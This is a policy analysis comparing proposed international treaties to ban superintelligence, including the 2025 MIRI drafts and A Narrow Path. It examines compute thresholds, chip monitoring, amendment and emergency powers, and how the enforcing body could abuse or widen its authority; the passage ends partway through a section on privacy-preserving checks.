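# Safeguards against abuse in proposed international bans on superintelligence

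## The proposals and the abuses they need to prevent

Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet. Several groups of researchers and campaigners think that building it with present methods could end in human extinction, and since 2023 they have published treaties and plans that would forbid the attempt everywhere. A worldwide prohibition needs somebody to carry it out: an agency, a council of states, or governments acting on its behalf. That somebody is the enforcing body, and most of the plans would let it inspect computers, stop research projects and punish those who defy it. The plans also contain clauses that limit what it may do. Such a clause is a safeguard. (Nuclear lawyers use "safeguards" for inspections, which is nearly the opposite.)

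### Why a ban needs an enforcer

A government gains very little by halting work toward superintelligence on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So each government may want the race to end without wanting to be the one that leaves it. A promise to stop doesn't help without verification, because each side will assume that the other is hiding a project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that no single country can check compliance by itself, because the supply chain for AI hardware runs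 through many countries.

Arms control has handled similar problems before, but imperfectly. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea built them after joining and leaving. The world has lived with those failures. Scher and colleagues do not think it could live with even one failure of a superintelligence ban, because they consider a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

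An enforcer that must never fail needs much broader powers than one that can fail occasionally. It has to see into every large data centre, including those in countries that never signed, and be able to stop what it finds. It can also justify almost any intrusion as small compared with extinction. Scher and colleagues list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks of their own plan, though they judge the present course riskier. They name the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, all of which the ban needs in order to work.

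### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the automated process that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Developers usually start with a long pre-training stage on huge amounts of data, followed by a shorter post-training stage that adapts the model for particular uses. Inference means running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. The proposed bans mainly restrict training, and people could keep using existing models.

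The drafts measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the figure 10<sup>24</sup> recurs in them. NVIDIA's H100, a chip made for AI work, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the 2025 drafts use as their standard. At full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while a thousand would need about twelve days. Real runs fall well short of full speed, but using more chips still shortens the time proportionally, which is why people who want to limit training look for large collections of chips.

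Those collections are expensive and fairly conspicuous, and the chips come from very few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a May 2026 digest of the Scher agreement, NVIDIA designs most AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Scher and his co-authors work.) A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would forbid any new training run on the scale of models that companies had already released by 2025. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

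### Five proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest of the texts. It carries only the name of Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, although Scholefield and colleagues cite it as joint work with Akash Wasil. The treaty would prohibit AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright, defining superintelligence slightly more loosely than usual, as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains". It provides no enforcer. States would report their own large stocks of hardware, refer their suspicions to the United Nations Security Council and meet in Geneva at least once a year. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds, conduct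 its own research on powerful AI and perhaps lift the moratorium.

*A Narrow Path* followed in October 2024 from ControlAI, a nonprofit whose founder and director is the same Miotti, as the host of Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* introduces him. His co-authors were Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Bilge had written a treaty of his own in 2023, which Miotti's compute cap drew on. *A Narrow Path* is a plan in three phases, with no treaty text to sign:

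- Phase 0, Safety, asks countries to act at home immediately, so that nobody can build superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AIs that improve other AIs and systems able to escape their environment, require models to be predictable and bounded, and license development above a certain size.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, so that the controls survive rivalry between states and rogue projects. One of its bodies, GUARD, would be a shared research project.
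- Phase 2, Flourishing, turns to a science of intelligence and to powerful AI that stays under human control.

The plan gives its most drastic powers to national regulators in Phase 0. They could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, have teams dismissed and individuals prosecuted, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets. The plan calls for these regulators to have adequate independence from politics. ControlAI has since focused on the national level with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to pass domestic laws first, which are meant to build consensus and pressure for a treaty.

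Scholefield and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, and Martin, an independent researcher, reviewed this literature in March 2025 and proposed their own design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It is the mildest of the five proposals and, strictly speaking, not a ban. Developers above a training threshold would submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government testing offices that Britain, the United States, Japan and others had set up since 2023, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would not create a new world agency, but it belongs in the comparison because the institutes would still have power over developers.

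In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "September draft"). Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, call their numbers guesses, and expect a real version to be several treaties. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs. All member states would sit in a Conference of the Parties. An Executive Council of 15 states would supervise the agency's work, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would track chips, review training runs and police research day to day.

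Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the November draft as members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. MIRI's page for the agreement dates it to 18 November 2025. Much of the wording matches the September draft, including the operational definition of superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is narrower than the ordinary definition. Both drafts forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require advance reports of runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Both use the term "Protective Actions" for the coercive measures, up to military strikes, that states may take against a superintelligence project.

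The proposed governance changed a great deal in those two months, though. The November draft has no conference of all members, and its Executive Council consists at first of the United States and China. Below the Council sits a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), again with a Director-General. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". They have a point, since a ban that either country rejected would be worth little, but the change takes away the vote that about 190 other states had in the previous draft.

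### Where governments stand

No international treaty banning superintelligence exists. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). This commits the two countries to talks but not to any limit on AI. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press describes as self-policing (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. On 4 October, Trump picked Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (*Trump Names National Intelligence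 Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026).

In May, MIRI sketched a path to a ban in which Washington and Beijing would first jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits that each could verify, followed by a ban and a wider membership. An incident channel is an early step on this path, so the safeguards in the drafts are untested, and nobody has yet had to bargain over them. This may be a good time to read them closely, since first drafts tend to shape later ones.

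### Four abuses

One danger is that an enforcer strong enough to make a ban work would widen its own remit, and it may have honest reasons to do so. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year. If that continued, the smallest collection of chips worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate. Both 2025 drafts start monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip). After four years, the equivalent threshold would be about a fifth of one chip. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would by then have reason to monitor home computers.

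Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they call the idea morally undesirable. They propose restricting research that makes algorithms more efficient, so that inspectors would visit laboratories instead of people's homes. That may be the better option, but the example shows how hard this abuse would be to recognise, because a necessary extension of the controls and a power grab would both be announced as a technical change to a threshold.

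Another abuse is capture, in which one state, or two acting together, uses the enforcing body for its own ends. Under the September draft, a government must send the ISIA all the code for any sizeable training run before it starts, give agency staff supervised access to the data, and hand over saved copies of the model on request. Whoever controlled the agency could study a competitor's methods, delay its training runs, and ignore a project at home. Under both 2025 drafts, only member states may own or operate, without supervision, chips that could lead to superintelligence, so expelling or excluding a state would also harm it.

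Under the November draft, two states would be in control from the start, without anyone needing to conspire. MIRI writes that the Council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China alone. Control would also become more valuable toward the end of the ban, because the states in command of the enforcer when it ends would have a large say in who builds the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, and Miotti's future agency would do research on very powerful systems from the start.

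The third abuse most threatens people inside the member states, because governments would have to enforce the treaty on their own citizens. To detect forbidden research, the November draft relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and it has each country create or empower a domestic agency for the purpose. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The total burden would therefore be small, but it would fall heavily on those people. A government with a grudge against a professor or company would have a new reason to question them and could cite an international obligation when doing so.

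Vague terms would make abuse easier. Scher and colleagues call their definition of AI possibly too broad and want it refined to clearly exclude spellcheckers. International oversight may not help much, because inspectors check whether a country enforces the ban too weakly and have little reason to object if it enforces the ban too strictly.

Last, the enforcing body could outlive its purpose. The November draft is meant to stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. It suggests some tests for when that point has been reached, such as a research field with a record of several years of solving alignment problems (the problems of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend) and an established consensus that its methods work. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are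 all reasonable, but it is not obvious when any of them would be met. Miotti's treaty would let the agency lift the moratorium once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would then judge whether the danger had passed, even though its staff and budget depend on that danger. And even if the fear faded, some people would still have uses for a register of the world's AI chips and a corps of inspectors.

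These abuses make one another worse. A captured enforcer has a strong incentive to widen its remit and keep operating. Drafters cannot eliminate the risk by adding more restrictions on enforcement, because each one also gives real violators more time or more room to hide.

### Four questions for every safeguard

All of the drafts contain sentences that would be excellent limits if somebody made the enforcing body obey them. To find out whether anybody could, it helps to put the same questions to each clause:

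1. Who decides that the enforcing body has broken the limit?
2. Can the enforcing body, or the states that control it, block that decision?
3. Who would notice the breach in the first place?
4. What follows once somebody has established it?

Under the September draft, a government that wants to permit a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must report it to the ISIA beforehand. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved automatically. This protects very well against obstruction by delay, because nobody in the agency can block a run by doing nothing. The applicant is certain to notice when the time runs out, and the training may then go ahead without any further decision.

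The second half of the same sentence takes most of that away by letting the ISIA extend the period as often as it likes, provided it gives notice that it needs longer. A government that finds the delay excessive can appeal to "the Director or the Executive Council", so the agency's own head or governing organ decides whether the agency has taken too long. Both the government and the company behind the application would notice a delay, but only the government may appeal. The clause sets no deadline for a ruling and states no remedy if an appeal succeeds.

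## How narrowly the ban is defined, and who can widen it

An obvious way to restrain an enforcing body is to limit what it can enforce. Scher and colleagues cite a narrow scope of authority, along with shared control and transparency, when they answer the objection that their plan would enable authoritarianism. How much protection a narrow scope gives depends on what the treaty bans when it takes effect and on who can change that later.

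### Where the line runs at the start

The 2025 drafts define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, a definition that almost nothing meets. A system that outdid every human at science and business but couldn't kill everyone would not count. No inspector can test whether an actual machine meets the definition, and the answer depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. So the drafters instead limit the amount of computation used in training, which an inspector can count.

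Both drafts ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require supervision for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and allow smaller runs without permission. Post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, is capped lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a treaty can't stop people from using these models, but it can try to stop them from making large modifications.

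Chips can do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers, so a developer might try to hide a large run that way. To prevent this, both drafts count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

These limits would hardly affect ordinary people. The largest set of chips that anyone could keep unmonitored is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a set, running at half its full speed with 8-bit numbers, would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist therefore won't exceed either limit by accident. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 plan by Anthony Aguirre, gives an example with a training limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher than the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. The example also limits inference to 10<sup>20</sup>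 operations a second, or roughly a hundred thousand H100s at full speed.

The November draft restricts the supervised band much more tightly than the September draft. Under the September draft, a run may start if the ISIA fails to answer in time. Under the November draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a run in writing, at the training site, before it starts, and either may refuse or demand changes. The November draft also limits developers to techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. This bans every unlisted method, including those not yet invented, so the ban in this band expands as new methods are developed, without anyone having to vote for it.

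*A Narrow Path* bases its bans on what AI systems can do. In a brief for American policymakers, ControlAI restates the paper's bans on AIs that improve other AIs or escape their environment, along with a rule that no AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks. The brief also forbids "unbounded" AIs, which it defines as those without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI won't use certain dangerous capabilities.

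These four prohibitions track danger more closely than a limit on computation does. A small training run that produced a dangerous model would fall below such a limit but might well breach one of these rules. However, the prohibitions give the regulator more discretion. Even an authorised connection to an outside network becomes illegal if the regulator "deems the degree or scope unsafe by design". Read literally, the ban on AIs improving AIs would cover a coding assistant that fixes a bug in another model's training software. The blogger starship006 (2024), who thanks ControlAI for trying, calls the four conditions "fairly costly" and expects the measures behind them to be unpopular.

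Enforcing the cap on general intelligence also requires a way to measure general intelligence. *A Narrow Path* puts the "science and metrology of intelligence" in Phase 2, when the ban has already been running for years. Until then, a regulator needs proxies. In its brief for other countries, ControlAI has an AI Safety Board define the thresholds and capabilities for licensing, and describes the arrangement as flexible. That flexibility would let a national board change the licensing criteria without asking any other country.

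### The presumption and an open-ended term

The number of operations in a training run doesn't show what the developer wants to build. Both 2025 drafts therefore presume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it lacks explicit authorisation and violates the limits on training in Article IV. This presumption is reasonable because intent can't be observed directly, and a developer caught with an enormous secret training run could claim it was for medical research. ControlAI, by contrast, asks national parliaments to ban the *deliberate* development of superintelligence, which would probably require a prosecutor to show what the developer was trying to do.

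The presumption clause has no words that would let a developer prove an innocent purpose. This matters because both drafts let states take Protective Actions against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI", and the clause presumes that aim whenever someone exceeds a numerical limit without permission.

The definition also changes when the compute limit changes. Suppose a company under the September draft plans a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The ISIA doesn't respond for 30 days, which counts as approval, so the company starts training. The Director-General then lowers the limit to 10<sup>23</sup>. The run now exceeds the limit, and it is hard to call approval by silence "explicit". On a literal reading, the company has begun to pursue superintelligence without changing anything about the run. A sensible Executive Council wouldn't read the clause that way, but the wording allows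 it, and the drafters could fix this in a dozen words. The November draft largely avoids the problem because it requires written approval.

The term "dangerous AI activities" is also elastic. It covers whatever substantially raises the risk of a superintelligence, including precursor steps. Articles IV to IX spell out what it covers in training, chips and research, but its scope "may be elaborated and modified" later, as states apply the treaty and as the agency (the Technical Body in the November version) does its work. That provision specifies no vote or procedure for making such changes.

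A wider definition of dangerous AI activities would broaden the grounds for inspections. Under the September draft, credible information about such activities is enough for the ISIA to seek a challenge inspection, which gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site. A majority of the Council must approve each inspection. The draft also requires a majority vote to change "specific definitions", which may include this one. However, the articles it names as examples begin at Article IV, and this definition is in Article II. A lawyer for the agency could plausibly argue that the agency can widen it through its own practice.

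### Who can move the line

There are several ways to make formal changes. For November, the table is based on the assumption that the United States and China are still the only members of the Executive Council.

| Change | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change, first 30 days | Director-General alone | Director-General alone |
| Keeping an emergency change in force | Majority of Council members voting | United States and China together |
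| Exception for a safe use | Two thirds of the Council | Technical Body, unless either country vetoes |
| Amendment of the main text | All member states | United States and China together |

The Director-General may use the emergency power when "inaction poses a security risk" to immediately change the computation thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research (the AI and chip research that the drafts control or ban), or the size of a covered chip cluster (a connected set of AI chips large enough that it must be kept in a declared and monitored facility). The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council has approved it.

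The expiry date is a safeguard because an order that the Council ignores ends without anyone having to prove that the Director-General was wrong. The clause otherwise offers little protection. Apparently the Director-General also judges whether a security risk exists. Nothing in the clause limits the size of a change, so a Director-General who can cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 can also cut it to 1. Neither text settles whether the Director-General may reissue an expired order. If so, thirteen consecutive orders would cover a whole year without a vote.

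Under the November draft, either Council member could probably stop a series of reissued orders on its first day, since each may veto the Technical Body's decisions. Under the September draft, the Council could dismiss a Director-General who kept reissuing orders, but this takes a two-thirds majority and would be harder than voting down an order.

The step from 16 to 8 is a realistic example. Scher and colleagues already think it might become necessary, and a note to the September draft says that 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. If the Director-General ordered the change, a university with 12 H100s would own an undeclared cluster the next day. Both drafts give governments 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters when the treaty first takes effect, but they set no grace period for clusters that a new definition creates. The Council might let the order lapse a month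 later, but the emergency clause has no provision for compensating the university for its losses in that month.

When the September Council considers whether to keep an emergency change, its members have 24 hours to look for consensus. After that, a majority of those "present and voting" decides. Ten of the Council's 15 members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all of them vote, six can keep the change in force indefinitely. Abstentions usually don't count under a rule like this, so if four of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough. The permanent members of the Security Council hold five seats but have no veto, so the majority need not include any of them. Opponents have one crude defence, which is to stay away. If six members do so, the other nine can't form a quorum and the change expires.

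Making an exception to the ban is harder than widening it. The September draft allows "carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which can permit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Director-General must deem the activity safe, and two thirds of the Executive Council must agree. That means ten votes if the fraction applies to the whole Council, or seven if it applies only to members present and ten attend. Six states could therefore prohibit a medical project by lowering a threshold, and the project might then need ten votes to continue.

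Some of that imbalance makes sense if one wrong permission could kill everybody. But the two-thirds rule doesn't consistently favor caution. The Technical Secretariat may raise or lower the general thresholds with an ordinary majority of the Council. The Council could therefore relax the limit for every developer with fewer votes than it needs to exempt one cancer model. The drafters probably wrote these rules separately and never compared them.

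The November draft makes exceptions easier to grant. The Technical Body may grant them for anything the Director-General deems safe, and they stand unless the United States or China vetoes them. This would probably allow a larger number of harmless uses, although each government could also veto an exception that mainly helped the other's companies.

The November rules for routine changes are less clear about whether a change needs approval or takes effect unless vetoed. In Article III the Director-General only "proposes" new technical definitions, while in Article XIV the Technical Body "may change" them, subject to a veto. If changes take effect unless vetoed, a Council member could not stop one simply by withholding approval, and a routine tightening would get less scrutiny than an emergency one.

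### Amendments

The two drafts have very different rules for amending the main text. In the September draft, any member state may propose an amendment, but a third of the members must support considering it, and then every member must accept it. The process is quicker if the Executive Council recommends the proposal, which then passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. If the treaty had as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 64 governments would have to support considering a proposal, and any one government could defeat it.

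This rule is one of the strongest safeguards in either text. The decision rests with states outside the enforcing body, and the Council cannot overrule an objection. A small foreign ministry might miss the 90-day window to object, but hundreds of people elsewhere would be watching. But unanimity also makes mistakes hard to fix, because a government that benefits from a clause that is too loose or too harsh can veto the correction. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, and that its members adapt it through review conferences every five years.

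In the November draft, the Executive Council circulates its amendments to all parties with an explanation. Other states can send suggestions through the Director-General, and the Council must consider these suggestions but need not adopt them. An amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. While the Council has only its two founding members, those two governments can rewrite the obligations of every country that has joined. They could also rewrite the limits on the enforcing body, including the 30-day limit on emergency orders.

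The article requires no support for amendments from anyone outside the Council, although Scher and colleagues write in their notes that amendments "require substantial support from the parties" and must clear "a high bar". By "the parties" they may mean the two Council members, or they may expect the United States and China to consult widely. Either way, a country that joined because of the notes would have no clause to invoke if the Council amended the treaty without its support.

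They defend consensus on the grounds that it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. They are probably right, since neither rival will readily let the other loosen the rules. But consensus would block a stricter ban only if one of the two rivals objected, and an extension that mostly burdened third countries might suit both.

The amendment rules offer less protection than they should, because the most important changes don't need an amendment. Both drafts reserve amendments for things like "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article, and they let the technical staff change "specific definitions and implementation methods" with the Council's consent. The thresholds fall into the second category. Lowering the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would forbid runs ten thousand times smaller than before without changing the article's purpose.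 A member state could object that so large a change was fundamental, but under both drafts it would have to take that complaint to the Executive Council.

### How fast the ban needs to change

The drafters have a strong case for allowing quick changes, because the computation needed for a given ability can fall suddenly, without the warning a gradual decline would give. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2 when it appeared, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If somebody found a similar improvement during the ban, a legal run just under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce what had previously taken about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A treaty that needed the consent of 190 governments to respond could not do so in time.

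The Technical Body could also test models from the supervised band to see whether a given amount of training had begun to produce more capable systems. Scher and colleagues warn that "overzealous actors" could impose "misguided restrictions" on the public for little or no benefit, so they want a careful review to follow each quick change.

Miotti proposes a slower method, in which a yearly conference of member states would review the thresholds, on the understanding that these will have to come down as algorithms improve. He doesn't specify a voting rule. Until states create the agency he hopes for, nobody could change a threshold between meetings. That protects against an official who oversteps their authority, but if someone made a dangerous discovery a month after a conference, states might not be able to adjust the thresholds for another eleven months. His treaty's ban could also be read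 broadly, because it covers "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems" along with superintelligence, and his definition of dangerous systems includes anything that poses a severe risk to national security.

Some emergency power seems necessary, but it's much less clear that it should last 30 days. The September Council can vote if it hasn't reached agreement after one day. A one-week order would leave time to call a meeting and read the evidence, and the other three weeks mainly extend the period in which one person decides. The 30 days are easier to justify in the November draft, since the United States and China might need a month to agree.

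The 2025 drafts would begin with a narrow ban, at least for people outside AI research, but the ban could become broader. Scher and colleagues reject the monitoring of consumer computers, yet they set no minimum for the cluster limit. The limit could therefore fall far enough to cover those computers, and each reduction could be an honest response to real progress. A minimum in the main text would help. For example, the treaty might require an amendment before anyone could lower the limit below one H100-equivalent. Any member state could then block that change under the September rules, but under the November rules the two governments that wanted it could first delete the minimum.

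## Verification through computer chips

Under both 2025 drafts, inspectors would check for banned training mostly by monitoring chips rather than people. Large training runs need thousands of AI chips, and hardly any private individuals own even a handful. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents exempts hobbyists, so an inspector who can account for the larger clusters has little reason to enter anyone's home or read anyone's messages.

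New chips are even easier to follow, because they come from so few places. Scher (2025) guessed in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories fabricate the main processors for all AI chips, but said this is hard to check. The treaty he described set its threshold at eight H100s, which he priced at $200,000 to $300,000, more than almost anyone could afford.

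Having few chip owners protects the public only while dangerous work needs rare hardware and inspectors are looking for AI training. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question is using these chips, so this protection would no longer help if inspectors ever had to check how people use AIs.

### Finding the chips

Governments would start by ordering owners to report every covered cluster. They would compare the reports with several years of sales records, look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity, and send people to check. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so the largest sites are easy to detect. Finding smaller ones takes more investigation. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing the people who build and run data centres, including ventilation technicians, and having police pose as buyers or sellers of chips.

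Some of these measures affect people who own far fewer than 16 chips. The notes to the November draft call for governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so that nobody assembles a cluster from loose chips. An appendix would also require location tracking on any chip that receives a performance or security update. A university department with two H100s would not own a covered cluster, but the government might have a record of the purchase and know where the chips were. However, Scher and colleagues don't propose a compulsory register for such chips, because they don't expect many loose ones to remain unaccounted for.

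The deadline for consolidating clusters is 120 days, but according to the appendix, the search for those of between 16 and 100 H100s is expected to continue for two years. A government that searched honestly would probably miss the deadline, and an unfriendly Council could exploit this fault in the timetable.

### Inside a monitored data centre

Suppose a company in Brazil owns 2,000 H100s in one building. Under the November draft, the company keeps its chips, and the cluster is probably large enough to stay in that building. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Brazil enters the site in a register that lists the location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and updates the entry at least every 90 days. Inspectors must be able to reach the building easily, perhaps within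 12 hours from an international airport.

The company must give the Technical Body 14 days' notice and get its approval before moving a chip. Another article requires the Technical Body to presume approval for sales and transfers among member states, which should make most moves routine. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body has certified its destruction, so the company can't just throw it away.

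Monitoring inside the building is continuous. The Technical Body may use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. This has precedents in the nuclear industry. The American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

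A camera can show that nobody has moved the chips, but not what they are computing. The operator therefore declares each workload, and the Technical Body can have someone run it again elsewhere to check the declaration. Scher explains that repeating a small piece may be enough, because if that piece matches the declaration, the whole workload probably does too. Rerunning still requires the model and its inputs, which for a chatbot include whatever customers typed.

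Limiting the speed of the cables between chips would reveal much less about customers. When a large model is trained, groups of chips each process part of the data and repeatedly exchange updates, while groups that only answer users' questions exchange very little. Slow connections would therefore allow inference but make large-scale training very inefficient, and an inspector could check the connections without seeing any customer's data. Scher calls this research early-stage, and the method's value depends on training continuing to need so much communication.

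The November draft allows gentler methods at sensitive sites, with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors. However, the clause defines sensitivity in terms of national security, so a defence ministry could ask for lighter treatment but a hospital or newspaper would have no obvious claim to it. The assurance that would help them is in a footnote, where Scher and colleagues say the methods would be "narrowly scoped when possible".

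### Permission to train, and who gets the data

At half speed, the Brazilian site would perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under three hours, so almost any serious training there would need permission. A run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would take about 28 hours, which is usually less than the wait for permission.

The September draft counted 30 days of silence as approval, but the November draft drops that rule. The American and Chinese inspectors must both sign, and they have no deadline and no duty to explain a refusal. The draft provides no appeal, so either inspector could stop the company by leaving the form unsigned.

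Scher and colleagues require both American and Chinese signatures because neither rival will trust the other's word. The rule probably works tolerably well between the two countries, since if American inspectors obstructed Chinese runs, China could obstruct American ones the next day. Brazil could not retaliate this way because it has no inspector of its own whose signature it could withhold.

Technical Body staff may look at a company's training data only under supervision, with logging and protections against copying, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site. These limits are useful because the host country arranges the supervision and so has a chance to notice a breach. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so without a log the company might never know about it. The drafters mention that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but their own articles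 provide no penalty for an inspector who leaks training data.

Inspectors can't take a disk out of the building, but Article X undoes much of this protection. The Technical Body may request saved copies of the model, including the finished one, and Article X requires it to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates". Under Article XIII, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but the draft doesn't specify which article prevails. A sentence giving priority to Article XIII would help.

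The September draft handles this better than the November draft, which lets two governments see everything and gives the others no equivalent right. Under the September draft, the ISIA keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give every member state enough information to judge the finding. This protects companies' secrets while still letting small states see the evidence behind a finding.

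Article X also creates a problem for whistleblowers. The November draft promises them confidential channels and, if they wish, anonymity. But if a Chinese engineer tells the Technical Body about a secret Chinese project, Article X, read literally, requires the body to pass the report to Beijing. An American engineer would have the same problem with Washington. Leaving out the engineer's name may not help much if only a dozen people knew about the project.

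| Matter | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to a request to train | Approved after 30 days, unless the ISIA extends the period | The run cannot start |
| Who approves the run | The ISIA | An American and a Chinese inspector, both in writing |
| Who receives data on declared runs | The ISIA, and all members if it finds a violation | The Technical Body, the United States and China |
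| Taking data off the site | Protections against copying | Forbidden to inspectors |
| Notice before moving chips | 14 days, with a chance for the ISIA to observe | 14 days, and the Technical Body must approve |
| Disabling chips remotely | No provision | The Executive Council, if it cannot verify compliance |

### Switching chips off

Under both drafts, owners must power down their chips when the enforcing body decides that its methods can't give "sufficient assurance" against prohibited use. The November draft adds remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips itself "if compliance cannot be verified".

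Neither power requires a finding that the owner broke a rule. The Brazilian company could declare everything truthfully and still lose the use of its chips because the Technical Body no longer trusted its own instruments. That is harsh, though it follows from the view that a single failure could kill everyone. But Article VII sets no time limit on a shutdown, gives the owner no hearing, and makes no exception for essential services.

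The risk is also greater for countries outside the Council. The Council's active decisions need consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, each can stop it from disabling chips on its own territory and can veto an order from the Technical Body to power them down. A non-member such as Brazil would have to persuade one of them to use its veto on Brazil's behalf.

A remote switch would let an enforcer shut down machines without local cooperation, removing one of the few ways a small state could resist if the enforcer were captured. An ordinary shutdown order requires someone in the building to turn the machines off, so a government that thinks the order is abusive can refuse and argue its case in public, though refusing might be a serious breach.

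Suitable switches don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand capable states would take two to five years to develop. They think retrofitting chips that inspectors already track could take one to two years. They also mention two stronger mechanisms that they left out of the draft. In one, the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. In the other, all new chips would need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so a government could stop another country's computers by not renewing its approval.

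### Checks that reveal less

Inspectors would have less information to abuse if they could confirm that a company obeyed the rules without learning its secrets. Researchers have made some progress on this since the drafters began their work, but nobody has a complete system ready to install.

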